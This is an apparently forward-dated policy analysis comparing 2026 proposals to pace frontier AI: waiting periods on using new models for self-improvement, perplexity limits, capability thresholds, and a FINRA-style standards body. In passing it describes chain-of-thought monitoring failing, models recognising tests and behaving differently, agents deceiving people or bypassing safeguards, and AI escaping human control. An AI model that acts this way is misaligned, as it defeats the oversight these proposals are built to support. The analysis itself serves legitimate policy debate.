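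Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Google did not wait, releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November and had since dipped below their offering price, rose about 8 per cent on the morning the essay was published. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that shareholders would revolt over a six-week delay.

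Anthropic's prospectus for the share offering gives reason for caution about future delays. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes its statement to investors that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Within two weeks of the listing, Amodei described a change to those timelines. Anthropic remained free to slow down, but it did not promise investors that it would do so again.

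### How the waiting period works

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end is ordinary work that labs have done with AI for years, such as writing code to filter training data. At the other end, a future model might build its successor, which would build the next one, with no human taking part in the process or understanding it. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should do it. Because it is hard to say which research tasks go too far, he proposes limiting when labs may use a new model rather than which tasks they may use it for.

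A lab that built a model significantly more capable than existing ones would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. An agency could extend the wait substantially, and there would be narrow exceptions for safety work. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would also give people time to study the model before the lab used it to help develop the next one.

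Suppose a lab has just finished training a model and starts work on the successor, which would take 150 days with the previous model's help or 120 days with the new model's. If the lab must wait 90 days before using the new model, it completes 60 per cent of the work at the old speed. With the new model, the remaining 40 per cent takes 48 days, so the successor takes 138 days, 18 days longer than without the wait. If the new model is much better at research and could have cut the whole job to 50 days, the last 40 per cent takes 20 days and the total is 110, so the same wait adds 60 days.

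| Length of wait | New model could cut 150 days to 120 | New model could cut 150 days to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 50 days |
| 14 days | 123 days | 59 days |
| 60 days | 132 days | 90 days |
| 90 days | 138 days | 110 days |

As long as the wait is shorter than the project, the delay equals the wait multiplied by the share of time that the new model saves. In the first case the new model saves a fifth of the time, so the delay is a fifth of 90 days, or 18 days. The rule therefore slows labs only a little while AI help is modest, but much more once AI does most of the work. This is an advantage over a fixed delay, because labs can accept the rule before it slows them much.

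The delay from a waiting period may currently be nearer the low end of the range. The Straits Times reports that METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If all AI help together halves development time, the newest model alone saves at most half of that time, and probably much less, because the lab can still use older models. By this simple estimate, a 90-day wait would now set a lab back by at most about 45 days per model.

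The right-hand column also shows that a lab could obey the rule and still work faster than it does today. With a 90-day wait, it would finish in 110 days instead of 150. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, criticised the whole plan on the same grounds. He thought the waiting periods were too short and said nothing in the proposals would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today" (Common Dreams, 2026).

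A fixed wait may also become less effective as models improve. When the successor is ready on day 110, the model that helped build it has already finished its 90-day wait, so the lab can use it without restriction. If the next successor is no harder to build, the older model can finish it in 50 days, before the newest model's own wait ends. The gap between models would shrink from 110 days to 50 even though the lab obeyed the rule. It would shrink even faster without a wait, but an agency that wanted to hold the pace steady would have to keep lengthening the wait.

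A lab could also reorder its work, starting with the tasks where the new model would help least, such as a long training run that mainly needs chips, and leaving the rest until after the wait. In the left-hand column, perfect planning could eliminate the 18-day loss. Real projects aren't so easy to reorder, but the table's figures are closer to the most time a lab would lose than to the least.

Anthropic's own 14-day wait delays the lab by only about three days in the first case and nine in the second. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) objects that even a 14-day wait for each of six generations of models would delay AI's escape from human control by only 84 days. He assumes no progress happens during the wait, so even 84 days overstates the delay. He wants Anthropic to adopt the longer wait whatever its rivals do, because he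 thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so.

The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days gives a rough idea of how much more a lab will do if the law binds everyone than it will do alone. Amodei defends the shorter period on the grounds that it at least prevents a new model from starting work on the next one immediately. It also lets the lab discover practical problems, such as how to separate capability research from safety research, while mistakes do little harm.

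### OpenAI's plan for limits relative to people

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose two principles for common industry standards. The first would limit how much more intelligent than people superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) can become. The second would require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

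The first principle goes beyond alignment. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand it. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. They say society should ultimately decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Altman added on social media that "the details will matter a lot" and that the position did not come naturally to him because he loves technological acceleration, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

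For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on monitorability, which is how well people can see and understand what a model is doing. Models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. One current method is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This fails if the written reasoning stops reflecting how the model reaches its decisions.

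OpenAI wants common standards for the reason given in the two-lab example. The company says it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable rules, and that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It also says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

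As Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* noted, the plan does not yet set the first limit that would trigger that commitment, or say who would check that labs complied or what would happen to a lab that did not. Amodei wants a law and an agency with the power to block models, whereas Altman and Brockman rely on standards that the labs agree among themselves, and they give governments no specific role. Their plan could therefore start sooner, but it would bind only labs that want a slowdown to succeed.

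### Perplexity as a common measure

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to decide when a model reaches a threshold. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had set out the idea on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published years of the company's internal scores.

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A model that gave a probability of 1 to every correct token would score 0, and worse predictions give higher scores. The test text must not have been in the model's training data, and OpenAI uses its own internal code as the test text.

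GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the right token a probability of about 37 per cent on (geometric) average, and GPT-4 about 40 per cent. A later model, at 0.76 (47 per cent), began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. He expects further leaps between 0.70 and 0.68 (around 50 per cent), but doesn't know what they will be.

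Pachocki worries that AI could soon discover much better pretraining methods, perhaps as early as 2027, and that safety research would not keep up. Perplexity would reflect those gains whether people or machines made them. Amodei's waiting period limits one way of producing better models, while a perplexity limit would apply to the models themselves. Pachocki wants labs to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to the tools that read a model's chain of thought. He does not say exactly what the milestone is or who would verify it, as Reuters noted in a report cited by International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

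Labs cannot directly compare their scores, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss (the sum of those minus logarithms) of 200. If one lab splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the average loss per token is 0.8 for the first model and 1.0 for the second, which wrongly makes the second look much worse. Dividing the total loss by the passage's length in bytes, which is the same for both models, would remove this problem.

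It would not remove the effect of training data. A model trained on a lot of code will predict code well even if it is no better at biology, so the choice of test text favours some labs over others. Microsoft did produce a comparable figure within days, reporting that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. But Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had access to OpenAI's test data. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called this a special case.

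Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's scores, because the test text is the company's private code. If OpenAI published the code, rivals could train on it and lower their scores without building better models. A neutral tester with its own secret texts could solve this if labs gave it access to their base models.

Perplexity also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. A reasoning model answers better by working through a problem in many written steps, which uses more computing power at run time but doesn't change the base model's score. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's scores barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because most of the progress came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released in that period.

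Some randomness in text can't be predicted, so scores can't fall to zero, but nobody knows what the lowest possible score is. Pachocki expects that as models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger jumps in intelligence. Small errors would then matter more. OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of its published curve is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Google DeepMind researchers say that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

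The published scores still show that pretraining at OpenAI sped up sharply in 2026, after years of little change. Outsiders can also use them to follow one lab's progress over time, even without comparing it to another's. Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common scale. Anthropic had not published its own scores by then, although Mowshowitz thinks securities rules after its listing may have made this difficult before 14 December. However, the scores do not compare models with people, so they provide little information about OpenAI's first principle.

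### Four ways to limit the pace

The two plans and the limit on computing power that Amodei set aside give four main options. They differ in what would have to be measured and how a lab could get around them.

| Limit | What is measured | Who could measure it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Computing power spent on training or capability research | The lab, with inspectors checking data-centre records | Better methods extract more capability from the same chips |
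| Capability threshold | Performance in tests of hacking, biology, automated research and similar skills | Government or licensed testers, at levels set by an agency | Tests miss an ability, or the model recognises them and behaves differently |
| Waiting period | Days since training ended, and what staff use the model for | Embedded evaluators with access to usage logs | Labs split a large advance into small steps or relabel capability research as safety work |
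| Perplexity limit | Prediction of unseen text by the base model | A neutral tester with secret texts | Gains from reasoning and later training do not show up |

A compute cap is probably the easiest limit to check from outside, because large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. It is also the easiest for labs to outgrow, by using chips more efficiently. If a lab doubles its efficiency every year, its effective computing power also doubles every year under a constant cap. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, prefers a limit based on perplexity to one based on compute, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency gains.

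Capability thresholds are the limits most closely tied to the actual danger, which is presumably why Amodei favours them. But Anthropic had found its own thresholds hard to apply because its tests of biological knowledge were inconclusive. A threshold on training is also hard to apply because a lab can't fully test a model that doesn't exist yet. The lab can test earlier versions and stop when they approach the threshold, but it needs to leave a margin for abilities that appear suddenly.

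Perplexity is more convenient because a lab can calculate it throughout a training run and stop when it reaches the limit. A sensible arrangement would use it as an early warning. A low enough score would trigger a full set of capability tests, including tests with reasoning switched on. This fits OpenAI's suggestion to use perplexity with other evaluations, though the company has not yet specified them.

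A waiting period requires judging only whether a model is "significantly" more capable than existing ones, not how dangerous it is. A lab could avoid the wait by dividing one large advance into several small ones. The rule also depends on knowing what people inside the lab are doing, so it would be hard to enforce without embedded evaluators. It targets the feedback from one model to the next, which the other limits don't address directly, but it wouldn't help with a model that was already too dangerous when its training finished.

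### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

Anthropic's critics have long accused it of seeking regulatory capture, that is, of trying to shape its industry's rules to keep competitors out. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, made this accusation in 2025. When Anthropic called for a temporary slowdown in June 2026, he replied, "you want the government to save us from... you", according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*.

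The economic argument for the accusation is that fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If audits, testing and legal work cost every company $50 million a year, they would take up half a per cent of the spending of a company that spends $10 billion a year, but 10 per cent for one that spends $500 million. That could decide whether the smaller company survives.

Amodei's plan largely avoids this problem for small companies, because it covers only those at or near the frontier. A start-up that builds an app on somebody else's model would have no obligations under it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, still objects, according to Freedom Bunker. He argues that when rules are written only for labs with "armies of lawyers", the incumbents get to write them and then shut out competitors. This objection is harder to dismiss, since a company trying to reach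 the frontier would take on the full cost just as it got there. But a company that can afford the chips to train a frontier model can probably afford the auditors too.

The limits on pace might even help challengers. If "significantly greater capabilities" means greater than those of every existing model, the waiting period would apply to the leader but not to a company that is catching up. If it means greater than those of the same company's previous model, every company near the frontier would have to wait. Legislators could settle much of the argument about fairness by choosing between these two readings.

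Le Pogam also complains that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about the officials who would have the power to stop it. An agency that can block training could favour certain companies or bow to political pressure. Courts can review its decisions, but slowly, and a delay of a few months matters in this industry. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the capture theory for a different reason. According to UA.News, he thinks real capture happens gradually and mostly out of sight, whereas the debate over AI is public and the public is wary of the industry.

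### Would the rules change what labs do?

Mowshowitz has the opposite worry, that the requirements would be too weak. He strongly supports independent audits of risk reports but wants to know who would do them and who would decide whether a report was good enough. He doubts that any requirements could stop a determined company from complying only on paper. He notes that Anthropic itself has written one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps another for its own use. Major labs already test their models before release, so a duty to test changes little unless bad results have consequences.

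The power to block a model would be such a consequence. Its strength depends on who bears the burden of proof. Unclear test results let a company go ahead if an agency must prove that the model is dangerous, but stop it if the company must prove that the model is safe. OpenAI's second principle and the capability thresholds in Amodei's outline both put the burden on the developer. When tests are as inconclusive as Anthropic's were, this choice could matter more than the exact level of any threshold.

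Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the research group LawAI, agrees with many of Amodei's ideas but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He points out that the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft in October. It would have overridden some state laws and prevented the government from blocking dangerous models unless they threatened imminent catastrophic harm, which is nearly the reverse of what the November essay proposes. UA.News reports that after the draft leaked, one of Anthropic's senior lobbyists promised to revise it.

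Amodei says he intends to make passing as much of his outline as possible a top priority. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will oppose strong bills in practice. To test this, he suggests that somebody write the law the essay describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports it.

### A ban instead of a speed limit

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think slowing AI development is not enough. In September they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. Casar responded to Amodei's essay by writing, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Sanders compared the situation to driving towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator doesn't help and the driver has to brake.

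The best argument for a ban is that the tests are weak. If they can't detect danger in time, it makes sense to stop well short of it. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argue that judging models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. According to Common Dreams, they fear that companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

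A ban also has the measurement problem. Someone would have to define when AI surpasses human intellectual capabilities, which current models already do in some fields but not in others. To stop a lab before it reaches that point, regulators would need to recognise a model that was getting close. The bill's temporary pause is easier to apply, because regulators could halt all advanced development without deciding which model is too capable. But it would also stop work on stronger models that might have turned out to be harmless and useful.

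Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei never explains why he thinks it can be done safely, or how Anthropic would find out in time that it was wrong. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. If so, Amodei and the supporters of a ban disagree mainly about whether other countries would join; otherwise, they disagree about whether anyone should build superintelligence at all.

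## Hassabis's July 2026 proposal for a US standards body

Capability thresholds, waiting periods and perplexity limits all need somebody to set the levels and check that labs keep to them. On 14 July 2026, more than four months before Amodei and Altman published those plans, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed that the United States create a standards body that could do this work. The body would test the most capable models before release and could coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger grew. Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind at the time. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) noted that he had stepped down by early August. He is now chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

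### Why he published it in July

Hassabis had worked on the plan for months and shown it to nearly every major lab. According to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026), he decided to publish it because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, which he called a "warning shot". He expected biological risks to follow, perhaps in a couple of years. He told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), that within 18 months such abilities could be in open-source models that no government controls.

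The US government had no settled way of handling such models. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order that set up a 30-day review before release, with a classified National Security Agency process to decide which models it covered, according to *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Companies take part voluntarily. Later that month, the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable its two most powerful models. The company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return without established rules. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

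Hassabis told the Los Angeles Times that working "in an ad hoc fashion" could not last. Smaller labs complained about the government's unpublished testing rules, and Nolan reported critics' warnings that the government might be quietly deciding which companies got a head start.

### How the body would work

Hassabis suggested either a public-private partnership under federal oversight or a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that makes and enforces rules for its members. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US securities brokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

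Hassabis proposed that the board include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, although CNN's report, which Scripps News carried, described them as staff. He told Axios that independent members would hold a majority. He imagined winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, serving alongside members from industry, government and the open-source world.

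Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need a lot of computing power and would compete with the labs for staff. This funding partly answers Karpf's worry about evaluators' pay, but it also means that the labs would pay their own examiners. Hassabis did not say how the body would collect the money. A compulsory fee set by a formula would be safer than voluntary contributions, because a lab could not cut its payment after a bad result.

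The body would choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold for each. A model that met the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer as a Frontier Lab. The body would encourage these labs to publish technical details of their models, protect their systems, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. Hassabis thought the Frontier Lab label would carry prestige, which would give companies some reason to qualify instead of keeping a model's scores just below the thresholds.

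At first, Frontier Labs would voluntarily give the standards body their models up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on tests for national security risks, including hacking and biological threats. It would also look for signs that AI agents deceive people or try to bypass their safeguards, and check whether a model writes out its reasoning in a form people can read. The lab would work with the body to fix any serious weakness found after release.

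Hassabis wanted the body to update its tests about every three months at first, and to drop any that became outdated or too easy. The labs would help design the first tests. Later, the body would write its own and keep them secret so labs could not train their models to pass them.

Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", the review could become compulsory. Every frontier model, open or closed and from any country, would then have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This second stage would be the larger change, since the June order already provided for voluntary reviews of up to 30 days. Hassabis didn't say who would decide when the tests had met that standard. He hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

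Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared Hassabis's plan with Amodei's and Altman's. Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that oversees aviation, that could block dangerous models from the day it opened. Altman preferred a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hassabis's body could start sooner than Amodei's agency because it didn't need compulsory powers at first, but labs could ignore its findings until it got them.

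### Where the design is weak

Hassabis modeled the AI body's funding and its relationship to the government on FINRA's. But FINRA does little to approve new investment products, as The Next Web pointed out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (2026), whereas the AI body's main task would be to examine new models. FINRA's record is therefore little evidence of whether such a body can test AI well.

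Thirty days is also short for laboratory trials of biological risk, so the reviewers would probably have to rely on the quick tests that Anthropic had found inconclusive. For the reasons Apollo gave, a check on finished models would come too late to prevent an incident like the Hugging Face attack, so the body would need access during training as well.

ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* asked why foreign companies, especially Chinese ones, would submit to an American body. The only reason Hassabis gave was access to the US market. That matters less to a company that publishes its model's weights than to one that sells a service to American customers, because people can download the weights from anywhere. American cloud companies might refuse to host an open model that failed, but nobody could recall the copies people had already downloaded.

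Hassabis had already called for a US-led standards body at a G7 meeting. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* described that proposal as "obviously self-serving", because companies would help oversee themselves, but recommended that governments accept it and add enforcement.

### What he wrote about a slowdown

Hassabis connects the standards body to a joint slowdown only in half a sentence near the end of the essay. He wrote that the approach could become stricter if the danger were serious enough, and that this might extend to "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs".

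A slowdown in "development" would go further than the rest of the plan because it would affect work inside the labs. A review before release delays customers' access to a model, but the lab can meanwhile train its successor and use the new model internally. The word "coordinating" suggests that the body would help the labs act together, and Hassabis didn't mention a power to order them to. He also didn't say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary. The independent members of the board would have no products of their own to protect if they made the decision, whereas requiring the labs to agree would bring back the two-lab problem.

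He also did not say how anyone would measure the pace, how long a slowdown would last or what would happen to a lab that broke it. November's waiting periods and perplexity limits could fill some of these gaps. In September, Hassabis wrote that Amodei's first pacing essay "points towards the right path forward" and that the concerns behind it were also why he had proposed a standards body, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

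A body like this could help in both versions of the two-lab example. In the milder version, it could collect evidence from every lab and tell each one whether the others were keeping to a slowdown. In the harsher version, a lab needs to fear a penalty larger than 2, and losing the American market might well be that large. But Hassabis attached this penalty to failing a safety test. A lab that secretly trained at full speed and then released a safe model would pass. To enforce a slowdown, the body would have to make approval conditional on complying with it, and inspect training as well as finished models.

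### The plan inside the White House

Press accounts rely on unnamed sources for most of what is known about the government's version, including the plan's progress through the White House, the draft executive order and the private conversations with Trump. Hassabis's essay and the executives' public objections are on the record.

Within days of the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. According to Claims Journal's reprint, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the plan was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about AI hacking and AI companies frustrated by unpredictable decisions. Both industries would help set the standards. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear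 who would pay for the regulator, what it would test, or what the SEC, which regulates securities markets, would do.

In mid-August officials presented the idea to Trump and to companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump and Zuckerberg then spoke by phone in the week of 17 August. A senior White House official told Politico that Zuckerberg had opposed the plan. Another person said that Trump had made the call, and that Zuckerberg had not asked him to change his position, only to appoint people who shared the president's light-touch approach. Meta declined to comment, so it remains uncertain whether Zuckerberg tried to stop the body or to influence who ran it.

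The Next Web reported that by early September the administration was also considering an idea from David Sacks, who had mocked the proposed regulator as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Sacks preferred something like the voluntary film ratings run by Hollywood's trade association, and argued that those ratings had spared the film industry more intrusive regulation.

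On 17 September the Wall Street Journal reported that Zuckerberg, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and Musk had each raised concerns with Trump, after which the plan did not go ahead. *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the report, adds that Wiles and Bessent had argued for more oversight and Sacks against it. Musk's concerns are surprising because in July he had publicly called Hassabis's proposal "a good starting point for discussions".

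A week later The Information reported that the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, separate from the order Trump signed in June. Accounts of the report differ on why the draft failed. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that it did not win enough support inside the administration. 李, in the Chinese account *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, blames public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang. Both explanations may be right, since outside objections would have helped the officials who already opposed the plan.

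According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved. House Speaker Mike Johnson similarly told CNN that there was "no consensus among them" and that AI leaders should meet immediately to work out standards, though he wanted the government to take part. The three labs were already talking. CNN's sources said that Hassabis's essay had prompted the talks and that they would continue with or without the administration.

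The labs wanted the government involved partly because they cannot bind one another, but the government wanted them to agree first. An agreement among these three would also leave out the executives who had objected.

### Zuckerberg's and Huang's reasons

Zuckerberg's main public argument was about China. In an August essay he wrote that delaying a model's release, even by a month, would "add significant risk to American leadership", according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call*. The Next Web noted that no public analysis had compared the harms of a month's delay with its benefits.

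A rough example suggests that a review would do less harm than it seems to. Suppose an American lab releases each model 120 days before a Chinese rival can match it. A 30-day review cuts its lead at release to 90 days. Later reviews do not shorten it further, because the lab keeps working on the next model while reviewers test the current one. The lab loses some sales and early customer feedback, but its technical lead stays roughly the same. Zuckerberg's argument is much stronger against a slowdown in development, which would reduce the technical lead itself if Chinese labs did not join.

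He also has a particular interest in open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download. Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026) reported that Meta has been trying to lead in these models and that he told G20 officials in September that governments should not restrict them. Hassabis's compulsory stage would have covered the most capable open-weight models.

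*Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Huang would rather see governments regulate products that use AI. He regards safety as an engineering problem for each company and thinks existing laws are enough. In an interview covered by Tom's Hardware in *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*, he argued that a company that knows its product is unsafe can choose not to launch it, and faces civil and perhaps criminal liability if the product causes harm. He said that if labs really could not contain their experiments, the answer would be to shut the labs down.

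Product rules would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them. Liability law might have, but it mostly applies after damage is done. Huang is right that a lab can hold back on its own, as the summer's pauses showed, but doing so does not stop its rivals.

According to *Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026), the three executives also all argued that the body would cement the dominance of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The objection has some merit, since the Frontier Labs would help write the first tests and provide much of the money. An independent majority on the board, open-source members and an exemption for weaker models would limit the danger, provided that the founding labs could not choose the independent members.

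Both sides had commercial interests. Nvidia earned about $89 billion of its $96 billion quarterly revenue from data centres, and Duprey points out that slower model deployment would hurt companies that have bet heavily on AI computing. Google would help shape rules that its competitors had to follow.

### What the labs lost without the government

The voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan could go ahead without the federal government, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning their own standards body. Trump seemed content with this. When he announced the White House Accord on 29 September, he said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*).

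But a private body cannot make anyone join. Under the compulsory stage, Meta, xAI and any Chinese company that wanted to deploy a frontier model in the United States would have had to submit it. Now they can stay out, and if even one capable lab keeps racing, the others may decide not to slow down.

The labs also lost the federal agency that could have overruled the body if it wrote standards that suited its founders. Now only the founders can limit their own influence, for example by giving independent board members the final say. The companies that feared a standards body dominated by three rivals therefore have more reason to worry about a private version than about the federally supervised one they opposed.

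No law would bar a model that failed the tests from the American market. A private body could expel a member or publish its test results, but this would deter a lab only if losing its membership or its customers' trust outweighed what it gained by racing ahead.

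## What earlier industry regulators show: brokers, nuclear plants and chemical firms

American stockbrokers, nuclear plant operators and chemical companies have all policed themselves through private bodies, with very different degrees of government backing. Nearly every broker must belong to FINRA, and a federal agency can overrule it. The nuclear operators' institute has no legal powers, but a strict federal regulator oversees the same plants. The chemical industry's programme had no outside inspectors for roughly its first 15 years, and hardly any penalties. Economists later compared its members with companies that had stayed out, and the comparison reflected badly on the programme.

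### FINRA's powers

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation, but its authority comes from the Securities Exchange Act. Under a section Congress added in 1938, the SEC may register an association of brokers only if the association can enforce securities law and its own rules against its members. The association must also accept any registered broker that the law doesn't disqualify, divide its costs fairly, and give accused members a fair procedure. At least one director must represent investors and the companies that issue securities. The association may not fix commissions or burden competition more than its purposes require.

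Membership was originally optional, but firms that relied on dealers' discounts had a strong reason to join. The law allowed an association to stop its members from giving outside brokers better terms than they gave the general public. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly every broker that deals with the public.

FINRA drafts its own rules, with advice from committees of member firms, and files them with the SEC. The SEC publishes them for comment and must approve most of them before they take effect, although uncontroversial changes can start at once. It can also rewrite FINRA's existing rules. FINRA's by-laws give public members more board seats than industry members, similar to the independent majority Hassabis wanted for an AI body.

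The members pay for nearly all of this. FINRA had operating revenue of $1.66 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). About 60 per cent came from regulatory fees, which depend on things like a firm's income, trading volume and number of staff. Another 23 per cent came from charges for services such as exams and registration, and 17 per cent from contract work, including oversight that FINRA carries out for stock exchanges. FINRA must file any change in its fees with the SEC, so a firm can't negotiate a lower fee for itself.

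Fee income on this scale also helps with the problem of evaluators' pay. FINRA spent about $1.1 billion on pay and benefits in 2024 and had about 4,200 employees at the end of that year, or roughly $260,000 per employee. This is well below the $400,000 that Karpf gives for entry-level jobs at Anthropic, but it is substantial, and no single firm decides whether to pay it.

### How FINRA inspects and punishes

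At the end of 2025, after a round of voluntary buyouts, FINRA had about 3,700 employees. It oversaw 3,184 firms, most of them small, with nearly 640,000 registered representatives in total. During the year its staff carried out 970 routine examinations, enough for nearly a third of the firms, and worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations prompted by a specific cause, such as a complaint. Its computers also processed an average of 885 billion market events a day to look for manipulation.

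When FINRA's enforcement staff bring a disciplinary case, a hearing panel decides it, and representatives of member firms can sit on some panels. The firm can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, and then to a federal appeals court. Penalties include a reprimand, a fine, a suspension, expulsion for a firm, and a bar from the industry for an individual.

FINRA expels few firms. In 2025 it expelled one and suspended four, while barring 187 people and suspending 235. From 2020 to 2024 it expelled between one and seven firms a year, according to FINRA's *Key Statistics*, which include cases it handled for exchanges. It imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, not counting $3.4 million in profits it made wrongdoers give up. According to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, FINRA assumes no income from fines when it sets its operating budget, so that it has no reason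 to impose them to cover its costs.

Most of these fines are small beside the budgets of AI companies. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* cites a count of ten fines of $1 million or more in 2025, two of them at least $5 million. A company that spends $10 billion a year spends $5 million in less than five hours. FINRA can deter brokers with modest fines partly because it can also end their careers. Deterring a frontier lab would require a comparable threat, such as losing the right to release a model.

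In 2024 FINRA reviewed more than 75,000 advertisements and sales communications, as well as filings for 1,209 public offerings, but it did not decide whether the securities were good investments. An AI body could therefore copy FINRA's fees, hearings and appeals, but would have to develop its own way of judging models.

### Alpine and the limits of private punishment

FINRA's long dispute with Alpine Securities, a broker in Salt Lake City, shows how far a private regulator can go in punishing a member. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* traces the case to 2019, when FINRA accused Alpine of charging unreasonable fees and misusing customers' assets. In March 2022, a hearing panel ordered the firm's expulsion, told it to repay more than $2.3 million and issued a cease-and-desist order. Alpine appealed within FINRA. In April 2023, while the appeal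 was pending, FINRA began a faster proceeding to expel the firm, claiming Alpine had violated the cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times.

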